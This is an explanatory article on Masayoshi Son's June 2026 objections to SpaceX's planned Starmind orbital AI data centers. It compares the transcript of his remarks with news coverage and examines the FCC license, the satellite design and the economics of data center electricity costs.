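# Masayoshi Son's criticism of Elon Musk's plan for data centers in space

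## What did Son say about data centers in space?

On 23 June 2026, Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor and SoftBank founder, argued against building AI data centers in space while speaking to shareholders in Tokyo. He was answering a question about Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX wants to launch up to one million satellites carrying AI chips. The constellation, called Starmind, won US approval in November. Both men have bet a great deal of money that AI will need far more computers, but they disagree about where to put them.

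A data center is a building that houses large numbers of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Data centers for AI use specialized chips, whose processing capacity the industry calls "compute". Companies often measure compute by the electrical power a site draws. An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that carries AI chips and runs on its own solar panels.

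Orbit is appealing mostly because sunlight is almost constant for a satellite on a suitable path. Such a satellite also needs no land or grid connection. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, that AI would be mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade, because he expects costs to become much lower in orbit.

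The exchange about space took place at the annual meeting of SoftBank Corp., Japan's third-largest wireless carrier. Junichi Miyakawa heads the company, and Son sits on its board. It is a subsidiary of SoftBank Group, the investment company that Son runs, but has its own stock listing and shareholders. SoftBank Group is a major backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### The exchange in Tokyo

The fullest record is SoftBank's Japanese transcript of the meeting, *第40回定時株主総会* (2026). A shareholder in the hall asked about space in the 22nd of 24 questions, but the transcript gives only the question's topic. Bloomberg reporter Min Jeong Lee writes in *SoftBank's Son dismisses Musk’s idea for orbital data centres* that the shareholder asked whether SoftBank planned anything similar to Musk's project.

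Miyakawa, who was chairing, answered first and raised a technical objection. He agreed that space makes sense as a way to generate more power, but he considered getting rid of heat there a hard problem in many respects. He based this on SoftBank Corp.'s years of work on satellites and on HAPS, aircraft that fly in the stratosphere and serve as mobile-phone masts. He still expected Musk to succeed eventually. SoftBank Corp. would not enter the field in the near term, he said, because Japan is still short of data centers by world standards and the company's job is to build them there. He did not oppose the space business or Musk's part in it, and had told the same shareholders earlier that morning that a SoftBank communications satellite was already in the United States, awaiting launch on a SpaceX rocket around November.

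He then asked for the view of SoftBank Group, and Son took over. Son began with praise, calling Musk a great reformer with an exceptional power to break through technical barriers. Lee's English for this is "remarkable agent of change". After that came an argument that comes down to four claims:

1. **Electricity is a small part of the cost.** The main benefit of orbit is power that is cheaper, or more plentiful. But electricity makes up only about 7% of the total cost of an AI data center, and chips and other items make up the remaining 93%.
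2. **Orbit brings costs of its own.** Even if the power bill fell by half, the saving would have to compete with the cost of carrying everything to space, with maintenance, and with the communication delay that comes with distance.
3. **Orbit will come too late.** Large-scale results in space will take ten years or more. The years directly ahead matter overwhelmingly more for the AI contest than anything that happens after them. The internet went the same way, with most of the winners settled early.
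4. **SoftBank will therefore build on Earth, and now.** Son wants an overwhelming capacity to construct data centers on the ground before thinking about a future in space that nobody can foresee. He closed with a Japanese proverb that Lee renders as "He who strikes first wins".

On Son's figures, $7 of every $100 spent on a data center goes on electricity, so halving the power bill would save $3.50. Orbit would be cheaper only if launch, maintenance and delay together added less than that. Even if electricity in space were free, the limit would rise only to $7. Son gave no estimate of these added costs. His argument assumes that sending computers to space and maintaining them there adds more than a few percent to their cost. Most listeners would probably agree, but nothing in his answer supports the assumption.

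Son said that power in orbit might be cheaper or more plentiful, but his 7% figure addresses only the price. Electricity's share of a company's budget is a poor guide to what more power would be worth if the company cannot get a grid connection at any price. Musk's case relies on this question of supply. Yicai's *孙正义质疑马斯克太空数据中心愿景* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet, recalls that when Musk announced his plans in March, he said that the supply of electricity on Earth is limited while in space the sun always shines. Lee's account of the benefit Son described mentions only lower electricity costs, so readers of the English coverage could not see that he had also raised the question of supply but not pursued it.

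### How the reports differ from the transcript

SoftBank (2026) published an English summary on the day of the meeting. It covers the questions about heat in the company's data centers and power use at its base stations but omits the one about space, so much of the later English coverage relied on Lee's report for Bloomberg. That report matches the transcript on the main points but differs from it in three ways that affect how strong Son's argument is.

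Lee did not report the 7% figure, writing only that electricity is a "small fraction" of the cost of operating a data center. *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk’s extraterrestrial data center idea* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the main American follow-up, also omits it. The figure did appear in Chinese-language coverage, including Yicai's report and TechNews' *孫正義批馬斯克太空資料中心毫無意義，AI 競賽只會在地球決勝負* (2026), from Taiwan. The transcript shows that Son gave both the 7% and the 93% himself. He cited no source for the 7% and did not break the 93% down further.

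Son compared chips and electricity within one total, so his 7% for electricity must be a share of everything a data center's owner spends, including the chips. Chips are a capital cost, paid once to build and equip the data center, while electricity is an operating cost, which recurs every year. The Business Times' *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk's idea for orbital data centres* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg report in Singapore, instead describes power as a tiny fraction of "total operating expense". That phrase would mislead anyone who takes it to mean yearly running costs alone, because electricity makes up a larger share of those.

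Son described the relation between the savings and the drawbacks of orbit as *semegiai*, a struggle between two sides that push against each other. He plainly thought the drawbacks would win, but he did not say so outright. News reports stated that conclusion more directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the extra costs would cancel out the savings. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk’s space data centres as an AI-race bet* (2026) says the company would hand its savings "straight back", and Yicai reported that the extra costs would far exceed them.

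The headlines went further still. TechNews had Son calling the idea utterly meaningless, and Yicai quotes him asking what the point of it is. In the transcript, Son does ask what there is to gain from a data center in space, but he uses the question to introduce the benefit, which is cheaper or more abundant electricity. Lee's "little merit" is a fair summary of Son's conclusion, but "meaningless" overstates it.

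The most important difference is about time. In Lee's translation, Son says "the next few years" matter much more than events "a decade or so from now". In the transcript, he uses the same length of time for both, comparing the next ten-odd years (*jū-sū-nen*) with what happens ten-odd years from now. "A few years" would be *sū-nen*, and a listener or an interpreter could easily have missed the first syllable.

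A company can tidy up a transcript before publishing it, so the printed version is not necessarily accurate, but two pieces of evidence support it here. Son's next sentence, on the internet, uses the same span again, saying that the winners were almost all settled in the first ten-odd years. And on the day of the meeting, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a matching quotation (Li Jia (李佳), in *孙正义反驳马斯克*), in which Son says that results in space will take more than ten years, while the contest in AI will be decided in about the next ten. Li's article also has "next few years" in other places, as does Yicai's, but both follow the Bloomberg report so closely that they add little independent support for that wording.

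Son's argument is weaker if the race lasts for the longer period. If the race ends within a few years and orbital computing needs more than ten, Musk's satellites would arrive too late even if Son's forecast were off by a lot. If the race lasts ten-odd years, orbital data centers would only have to arrive a few years earlier than Son expects to fall within the period he calls decisive. Musk expects them much earlier than that. According to Yicai, he thinks AI in space could be cheaper than AI on the ground in perhaps two or three years.

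The only evidence Son offered for his third claim was the comparison with the internet, which Lee and Quiroz-Gutierrez both leave out. He named no companies and did not explain what winning would mean. His answer to an earlier question about OpenAI at the same meeting gives some idea of the contest he has in mind. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing especially hard, that the lead changed almost monthly, and that each could still grow ten or a hundred times over. That describes a race at an early stage with room for more than one winner, which fits a timescale of ten-odd years better than one of a few years.

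### The wrong meeting, a borrowed phrase and Musk's silence

Son spoke on Tuesday at the subsidiary's annual meeting, where he represented the parent company, SoftBank Group, at Miyakawa's invitation. SoftBank Group held its own annual meeting the next day, Wednesday 24 June, and Son attended that too. Yicai places his remarks at "the annual shareholders' meeting" and introduces him as the head of SoftBank Group, which wrongly suggests that he made them at the parent company's meeting. Quiroz-Gutierrez distinguishes between the two days.

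At the Wednesday meeting, Son dismissed talk that AI is a financial bubble. DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026) quotes him as calling such talk "an insult to AI", while Quiroz-Gutierrez's article quotes him as calling it "blasphemy against AI". The difference suggests that English quotations from Son may not be reliable guides to his exact wording.

The phrase "a false solution to a real shortage", which has become attached to the episode, translates the headline of Begeek's *Data centers en orbite* (2026) and is not Son's. The French technology site published the article on 29 June, six days after the meeting. The article summarizes Son's position and relays comments by Kirsten Korosec, Sean O'Kane and Anthony Ha on what SpaceX and SoftBank each have to gain, but it does not present the headline as a quotation from any of them. Nothing like the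 phrase appears in the transcript or in Lee's report. It also does not fit what Son said very well, because the headline refers to a shortage of compute and his case against orbit rested on cost and timing.

Musk does not appear to have replied. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing two days after the meeting, recounts earlier quarrels between the two men but reports no response to this criticism, and no later reply has been found. Musk's closest statements to a reply came before June, especially his forecast of two or three years, which directly contradicts Son's forecast of ten or more.

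## What does Musk plan to build in orbit, and how far has he got?

Each Starmind satellite is meant to carry about as much computing hardware as one server cabinet on the ground. By early December 2026, SpaceX had a US license, a design for the first model, and a computer for it from the chipmaker Nvidia, but had not launched any of the satellites.

### From the application to the share offering

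SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency whose approval American companies need before their satellites can communicate with the ground by radio. The FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment a few days later, quoting SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The Kardashev scale ranks imagined civilizations by how much energy they use, and level II means harnessing the full power of the Sun.

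In March, SpaceX made a more practical case in its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). It argued that demand for AI computing was surging, and that orbit offered abundant solar energy and a way to get rid of heat.

In February, between those two filings, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company and developer of the Grok chatbot. TechBriefly's *Nvidia unveils space computing platforms for orbital data centers* (2026) links the purchase to the plan for data centers in space. The purchase also gave SpaceX a large need for compute of its own, which Starmind could help meet if it works. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who analyzed SpaceX's share prospectus, put the company's capital spending on AI in 2025 at $12.7 billion, about four times its AI revenue of $3.2 billion.

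A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. According to Tunguz, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it would begin deploying AI satellites in 2028. It repeated the common argument that power is scarce on Earth, and added that a solar panel in space produces about five times as much power as one of the same size on the ground.

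SpaceX warned in the risk section of its IPO filing that its plans for orbital computing "involve significant technical complexity and unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability", as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Three months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk had called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away.

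US law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits, as Reuters noted in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). A cautious lawyer would have insisted on a similar warning even if every engineer at SpaceX expected success. Still, the warning seems to conflict with SpaceX's *Starmind* page, its public introduction to the project, which says the satellites use "proven technology". Both descriptions can be defended, because SpaceX already flies solar panels and laser links on its Starlink internet satellites but has never run a data center with them.

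Investors who share Son's doubts will have little power to stop the project. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, states that Musk would hold enough votes to elect a majority of the board.

SpaceX showed the first satellite design, AI1, in a video on 8 June, four days before its shares were due to start trading. Quartz (2026) described the video as the clearest look investors had yet had at the technology. The share offering was then the largest on record. Son spoke in Tokyo eleven days after the planned first day of trading, so he was criticizing a plan that SpaceX had just used to attract investors.

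### One satellite

AI1 is a very large satellite made up mostly of panels. It measures 70 m from tip to tip and 20 m in height once unfolded in orbit, which TechSpot (2026) notes is wider than a Boeing 747-8. Quartz reports that its solar panels produce 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter, which implies 600 square meters of panel.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On AI1, pumps move liquid past the chips and out to a radiator, a panel that sheds the heat as infrared light. The radiator covers 110 square meters, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026). The design has spare pumping loops in case one fails, and shielding against tiny meteoroids that could puncture them. SpaceX claims cooling in orbit will take about a tenth of the power it takes on the ground, because the satellites need no chillers, fans or cooling towers.

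News reports disagree about AI1's computing power partly because they choose different numbers from the same specification. SpaceX gives 120 kW as the average and 150 kW as the peak. A figure of 175 kW has also circulated, but SpaceX does not use it on its AI1 page. The average is the best guide to what a satellite can do over time. At 150 kW the computers would use all the solar panels' power, leaving none for the pumps, lasers and steering. The satellite could therefore presumably run at its peak only for short periods, with help from a battery.

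Musk compared AI1 to one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which TechSpot lists at 140 kW. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a large data center holds thousands of racks. SpaceX has designed the satellite to take chips from any supplier, and plans to make its own chips with Tesla, Musk's car company, at a factory called Terafab.

SpaceX also advertises 70 kW of computing per ton of satellite. At that ratio, the satellite would weigh about 1.7 tons if the company used average power, or 2.1 tons if it used peak power. Either weight is remarkably light for a machine that includes a rack of servers, 600 square meters of solar panel and a radiator the size of a large apartment.

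AI1 is meant for low Earth orbit, at about 600 km. SpaceX intends to use sun-synchronous orbits, which keep the same angle to the Sun all year. In the most useful of these, the dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite follows the line between day and night and almost never enters the Earth's shadow.

The satellites will depend on Starlink to reach their users. A request to an AI model would go up to a Starlink satellite, which would relay it by laser to an AI1 satellite. AI1 would compute the answer and send it back the same way. SpaceX therefore does not have to build a second network of ground stations for Starmind, and the new satellites need very little radio spectrum of their own.

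### What a million satellites would amount to

A million satellites averaging 120 kW each would supply 120 GW for computing, about a quarter of the United States' average electricity use. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives the same total and estimates that it could power tens of millions of advanced AI chips, perhaps as many as 100 million.

On SpaceX's figures, the constellation would have 600 square kilometers of solar panels and 110 square kilometers of radiators. SpaceX would have to launch between 1.7 and 2.1 million tons of satellites, plus replacements for any that fail or wear out. For comparison, the company plans up to 42,000 satellites for Starlink, itself far larger than any earlier constellation.

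One million satellites is a maximum, and SpaceX has not committed to launching that many. A much smaller constellation could still matter, since about 8,300 satellites would supply 1 GW, the scale of the largest data center projects on the ground.

### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved part of the application on 25 November 2026 (order DA 26-1273). Its chairman, Brendan Carr, called the decision a "historic first", and Musk replied that Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world" (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Smith adds that nine companies, five of them American, plan to build orbital data centers, but only SpaceX has FCC approval so far.

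Starmind will send its data by laser, so SpaceX asked for radio frequencies only as a backup, to track a satellite, check its condition and send it commands if the lasers fail. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists two frequency ranges, one for signals to the satellites and one for signals back. The license doesn't allow SpaceX to use them for routine traffic.

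SpaceX had asked to fly at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC allowed only 500 to 1,002 km, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026). The order sets out six bands within that range.

The FCC also set deadlines, as it does for other satellite operators, so that no company can hold unused frequencies that others want. To count toward a deadline, a satellite must be working in its assigned orbit, as GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, describes them less precisely as launch deadlines. The table shows how much average compute SpaceX would have at each deadline if every satellite matched AI1, and how many satellites a day it would have to add to meet only the license's minimum requirements.

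| Deadline | Satellites working | Average compute | Satellites added per day since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kW | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | about 140 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | about 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | about 685 |

The first deadline is very easy to meet, since SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite working. The later deadlines are extremely hard. SpaceX would have just two more years to add almost 100,000 satellites, and in the final two years it would have to launch between 1,200 and 1,500 tons of satellites every day. It could avoid the highest launch rates by starting early, as it says it will.

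Son forecast that large-scale results would take ten years or more. SpaceX's license gives it until nine years and five months after that forecast to put 100,000 satellites in orbit. If it meets the deadline, it would have 12 GW in orbit slightly before Son expects any large-scale results. However, the FCC adopted the deadline as a condition of keeping the frequencies, so it does not show that SpaceX can build the satellites in time.

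### Debris and the objections

The FCC put off an important decision about what happens to satellites when they stop working. It normally requires operators in this part of space to make sure a satellite burns up in the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of the higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun instead.

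For now SpaceX can use only the lowest altitudes. An unsigned GeekRadar article, which follows the order closely, reports that the FCC accepted the debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. The other four begin at 686 km or higher, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it deploys anything there. It must also justify any disposal method other than reentry. The 600 km altitude SpaceX gave for AI1 in June seems to be just above the two open bands, so the first satellites will probably fly a little lower.

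Amazon and Viasat, which both opposed the application, sell or plan to sell satellite internet in competition with Starlink. They have a commercial reason to slow SpaceX down, but they also have their own satellites to protect. Between them, the objectors cited the risks of radio interference, collisions and debris.

The FCC gave the other operators most of the protection from interference they could reasonably want. SpaceX must coordinate its use of the frequencies with them. If its backup radio causes harmful interference, SpaceX must stop transmitting at once until it fixes the problem, and it cannot complain about interference from others.

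The answer on collisions is weaker. Besides the debris plan, the FCC requires SpaceX to report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered, and how often operators had to act because two objects were getting close. These reports will help outsiders see whether the risk is growing but will not reduce it. The risk could be considerable, because the best orbits for solar power occupy a small part of the space around the Earth and other companies want to use them too.

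Astronomers got the least. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It expects large satellites in high orbits to stay bright for longer after sunset than smaller, lower ones, and fears that their heat will interfere with infrared telescopes. Neither effect has been measured for Starmind because none of its satellites are in orbit yet, but Starlink satellites already leave streaks across telescope images. AI1 satellites are far bigger than Starlink satellites, and there could be more than twenty times as many.

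The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, had asked for a wider technical review. It wanted the FCC to consider the pollution from so many launches and how very large numbers of satellites burning up would affect the upper atmosphere.

The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment lie outside its jurisdiction. That may be legally correct, but it means the agency approved a million satellites without deciding whether the harms would be acceptable. The astronomers complain that no other licensing agency can consider those harms either.

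The FCC also did not test the economics. It said that Starmind could attract investment and support American leadership in AI, which is a reason to let SpaceX try. But a license to use backup radio frequencies is not evidence that computing in orbit will be cheaper than on the ground, or that anyone will want to buy it. The decision neither strengthens nor weakens Son's objections about cost and timing.

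### The computer and the first launch

Six days after the FCC's decision, Nvidia introduced Kyber Galaxy, a space computer it designed with SpaceX. Wall (2026) reported in *The heart of Starmind* that the computer will go into Starmind satellites and possibly those of other companies.

Kyber Galaxy is a modified version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that Nvidia sells for ground data centers. It has 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, and 36 conventional processors. The main change is that it is a third of the usual size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The lower weight is a step toward a satellite of about two tons, and it reduces launch costs, which were among the costs Son had in mind. With one such computer on each satellite, the full constellation would have 72 million graphics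 processors, which fits the range Ars Technica gave in July.

Nvidia describes Kyber Galaxy as a machine for inference, which is running trained AI models to answer requests. Inference suits separate satellites better than training does, because a single rack can answer many requests by itself, while companies train the largest models on thousands of racks that constantly exchange data.

SpaceX gave 2028 as the start of deployment in its prospectus, but by August the company and Nvidia were aiming for 2027, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*, also gives 2027 for Kyber Galaxy. The two dates may not conflict, since SpaceX could launch a few test satellites in 2027 and begin regular deployment the year after. SpaceX is also building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, which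 it says could be producing AI satellites by the thousand as soon as late 2027.

On 8 November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Orders 6,000 Racks for Orbital Data Center in 2027* (2026) reported an order for 6,000 racks and a plan to deploy 1 GW in space, which would be an even faster start. With one rack on each satellite, 6,000 AI1s would supply 0.72 GW on average and 0.9 GW at their peak, less than the reported 1 GW. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia appears to have confirmed the order, so it is best treated as a rumor until better evidence appears.

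The plan depends on Starship, the very large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing. SpaceX calls the rocket critical to getting such large satellites into orbit, and as of 14 November 2026 it was still making test flights.

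## Is electricity a small part of what AI computing costs?

Son's figure of 7% is about right. In estimates from 2025 and 2026, electricity makes up 3% to 14% of the yearly cost of an AI data center, and most are 5% to 8% at typical American power prices. But a company moving to orbit would avoid other costs besides the power bill, so the figure supports Son's conclusion less than it seems to.

### What a gigawatt costs to build

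In late 2025 the broker Bernstein estimated that one gigawatt (GW) of AI data center costs about $35 billion to build, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The estimate is for racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The dollar figures in the table are Bernstein's percentages multiplied by that total, and the last row is the remainder.

| Item | Share of building cost | Cost per GW |
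|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 39% | $13.7 billion |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6 billion |
| Conventional processors | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | $0.4–0.5 billion |
| Power and cooling equipment | nearly a third | $11–12 billion |
| Everything else, including the building | about 10% | about $4 billion |

The largest power and cooling items that Bernstein lists are generators and turbines at 6% of the total, transformers at 5%, and backup power supplies at 4%. Cooling is only about 4%.

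Nvidia's figure was much higher, at $50–60 billion per GW. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating later, more expensive chips, and prices have since risen. In June 2026 Young Liu, the chairman of the Taiwanese server maker Foxconn, put the cost of a 1 GW site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips at $47 billion (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The site would hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each.

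Liu's estimate may not be independent of Bernstein's. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein estimated the same price per rack. Morgan Stanley's estimate is closer to $8 million.

Almost all of the increase from $35 billion to $47 billion comes from the computers. By Liu's figures, the racks cost $32.4 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion for the rest of the site. Bernstein's 2025 split works out to $20.2 billion for computing hardware and $14.8 billion for physical infrastructure, so the cost of the site barely changed. CRA (2025), from the consulting firm Charles River Associates, gives a slightly lower figure of $12 million per megawatt, or $12 billion per GW, which must exclude the chips.

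This trend helps Son's argument, because as each gigawatt of computers gets more expensive, electricity becomes a smaller part of the total cost unless power prices rise just as fast.

### Electricity's share, step by step

The best test of the 7% is a cost model from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It covers a typical data center belonging to a large American cloud company, with 1 GW of computing equipment, and puts the full cost at $8.5 billion a year. The electricity bill follows from the model's inputs:

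1. The computers run at 71% of their capacity on average, so they draw 0.71 GW.
2. Cooling and other overheads add 14%, which brings the site's average draw to 0.81 GW.
3. A year has 8,760 hours, so the site uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh).
4. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the bill is about $590 million.

That is 7.0% of $8.5 billion, almost exactly Son's figure. He may or may not have done a similar calculation.

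Most of the other 93% is the yearly cost of the hardware. Epoch AI calculates this with a capital recovery factor, which converts a purchase price into equal yearly payments, like those on a loan. The payments cover both wear and the cost of the money tied up. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, so a $100 server costs $24 a year. At an interest rate of 8%, that implies the servers last a little over five years. The factor is 0.13 for the building, which lasts much longer.

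Epoch AI's total depends heavily on how long today's chips will stay worth running, which nobody knows. It rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Power prices vary too. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, by the venture capital firm Wing, treats 5 cents per kWh as a good long-term contract price in a cheap market and gives 9.2 cents as the average for American industry. *1 GW AI Data Center Electricity Consumption and Cost* (Fazal, 2026) estimates a bill of $876 million for a one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year, which implies 10 cents per kWh. Bernstein used 15 cents. The next table shows electricity's share of total yearly cost in Epoch AI's model at these prices.

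| Power price per kWh | Chips last 3 years | Chips last about 5 years | Chips last 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 8.34 cents | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| 10 cents | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 15 cents | 8% | 12% | 14% |

Son's figure is near the middle of the table. Electricity's share would be twice as large only if power were expensive and the chips stayed useful for seven years.

Liu's numbers seem to contradict this. He put the electricity bill at $1.3 billion a year and the hardware's depreciation, the value it loses each year, at six times as much. Electricity is then one-seventh of the two combined, or 14%. But $1.3 billion is what the site would pay if it ran at full power all year at about 15 cents per kWh. At Epoch AI's price and load, it would pay about $520 million, and electricity's share would drop to 6%.

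Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst who made the 2025 estimate, later put depreciation slightly lower, at about $7.2 billion a year (Rasgon 2026). Liu's prices give the same result if the racks last five years and the rest of the site lasts twenty.

Electricity would matter slightly more to a company that makes its own chips, as SpaceX plans to do with Tesla. Nvidia keeps around 70% of its sales as gross profit. Bernstein calculated that this profit made up about 29% of spending on AI data centers, and estimated that using custom chips would cut the cost of building a site by about 19%. With Epoch AI's recovery factors, price and load, that saving would raise electricity's share of computing costs from about 7% to 9%.

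### Why the accounting matters

The 7% figure is correct only if each year's spending includes the cost of the chips. Without the chips, electricity is the largest cost of running a data center, according to Bernstein's 2025 estimate, and staff costs are negligible. The English reports that refer to "operating" costs are therefore right only if those costs include depreciation. Rasgon does include it, and calls it the dominant operating cost.

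The right measure depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to keep running five-year-old chips should ignore what it paid for them, because that money is already spent, and consider mainly the power bill. A company choosing between a new site on the ground and new satellites has to buy chips either way, so it should compare total costs, as Son did.

Comparing one year's electricity bill with the cost of construction can also make electricity look too small. At Liu's site, that bill is $1.3 billion, less than 3% of the $47 billion construction cost, but the operator would pay it every year and buy chips only once every few years.

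### How much extra cost could free electricity pay for?

Son's figure sets a limit on how much more everything else can cost in orbit. Suppose a data center on the ground costs *T* a year, and electricity is a share *s* of that. Everything else then costs (1 − *s*)*T*. If electricity in orbit is free and everything else becomes more expensive by a fraction *r*, the two options cost the same when:

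(1 − *s*)(1 + *r*)*T* = *T*

Solving for *r* gives *s*/(1 − *s*). If electricity's share, *s*, is 7%, the limit is 0.07/0.93, or about 7.5%. If orbit raised all other costs by more than that, the ground would be cheaper even if power in orbit were free. In Son's own example, where orbit only halves the electricity bill, the limit is 3.8%. With free power and a 14% share, the highest in the table, the limit is still only 16%.

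A limit of 7.5% leaves almost no room for the added costs of orbit, such as launching the hardware or replacing it sooner. At Liu's prices, if racks last five years on the ground, losing less than five months of that life in orbit would add as much to yearly costs as free electricity saved. If electricity were the only thing that orbit made cheaper, Son would almost certainly be right about cost.

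### What else orbit would save

Moving a data center to orbit would save more than electricity. A satellite needs no land, building, grid connection, transformers, backup generators, chillers or cooling towers. Son left all of these in the 93%, as though a company would still have to pay for them in orbit. This is the best reply to his argument, because these items cost far more than the electricity.

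The table below recalculates the limit with the whole site counted as a saving. It converts the building costs from Bernstein and Liu into yearly costs with Epoch AI's recovery factors, and uses Epoch AI's power price and load for both. It leaves out smaller items such as taxes and maintenance.

| Per GW | Bernstein, 2025 | Liu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware, per year | $4.8 billion | $7.8 billion |
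| Building, power and cooling equipment, per year | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Electricity, per year | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Limit if orbit saves only electricity | 8% | 5% |
| Limit if orbit also saves the whole site | 51% | 31% |

Including the site raises the share of cost that orbit could remove to 34% on Bernstein's figures and 24% on Liu's. The same formula then gives limits of 51% and 31%, several times higher than the limit from Son's 7%. The 31% limit may be slightly too high, because the non-rack part of Liu's total probably includes some networking, which satellites would also need.

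The saving could be larger still where the grid is weak. In *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom*, Huang (2026) reports that suppliers complain that most cost models count only the electricity a data center uses and leave out generation, transmission and grid equipment. Epoch AI's model includes substations but assumes that the site draws all its power from the grid. Epoch AI says that on-site generation would probably raise the cost of the facility. But the price of grid electricity already covers much of the cost of power stations and lines, so adding their full cost would count that part twice.

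A more serious weakness in the reply is that a data center in orbit still needs substitutes for most of this equipment. Solar panels replace the grid connection, radiators replace the cooling plant, and the body of the satellite replaces the building. The higher limit therefore has to cover the cost of these substitutes as well as launch.

Bernstein's figures give a rough estimate of that budget for one satellite, since SpaceX's AI1 is meant to carry about as much computing hardware as one rack. On the ground, each rack needs $2.5 million of physical infrastructure, which costs $325,000 a year at a recovery factor of 0.13. Electricity adds about $90,000 a year. A satellite would avoid both costs, saving about $415,000 a year. If it lasts as long as its chips, those savings would cover about $1.7 million for the satellite and its launch, not counting the computer. If it saved only the electricity,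 the budget would be about $365,000.

Even with the electricity added, the budget is smaller than the infrastructure's $2.5 million cost, because a building lasts longer than a satellite. The owner of a data center on the ground can replace the racks and keep the hall, transformers and cooling pipes. SpaceX would have to launch new solar panels and radiators with every new set of chips, unless it found a way to replace the chips in orbit.

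*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) uses the same kind of test. It compares orbital systems with ground infrastructure costing $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, or $10–40 billion per GW. The top of that range is more than Bernstein's price for an entire data center, including chips. Since orbital and ground data centers both need chips, the lower end is the fairer comparison, and it is close to the $12–15 billion that CRA, Bernstein and Liu imply for the site alone.

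Son's number is sound, but it isn't enough to answer the question of cost, which depends on whether SpaceX can build and launch everything around the computer for about $1.7 million per satellite.

Electricity's low share of costs also supports Son's position in a way he did not mention. If electricity is 7% of a company's total costs, paying twice the usual price for power would raise those costs by only 7%. Ostrovsky (2026) uses this reasoning in *What you need to know about AI energy use* to argue that operators who can afford the chips will probably be able to pay for the power, for instance by building gas turbines quickly. As long as more power is for sale at some price, an AI company can outbid most other buyers and keep its data centers on Earth.

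## What is in short supply on Earth: chips, electricity or sites?

Chips, electricity and suitable sites were all scarce in 2026. A memory shortage limited how many AI computers manufacturers could make, and waits for power limited where and how soon companies could switch them on. Data centers in orbit would avoid the waits for power and sites, but they would need the same chips as data centers on the ground.

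In his February interview, Musk based his case for orbit on AI's energy needs, the limited land for solar panels, and red tape, according to Fortune. He also argued that only space would let AI keep growing. In the Cheeky Pint transcript of the interview, Musk agrees with Patel that he means terawatts, and adds that the United States uses half a terawatt on average. A terawatt is 1,000 GW, about nine times the average draw that the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts for all the world's data centers in 2030. The Earth's ultimate limits are therefore too distant to decide whether data centers on the ground or in orbit win out over the next ten years or so, but delays in getting power could decide it.

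### How much electricity data centers use

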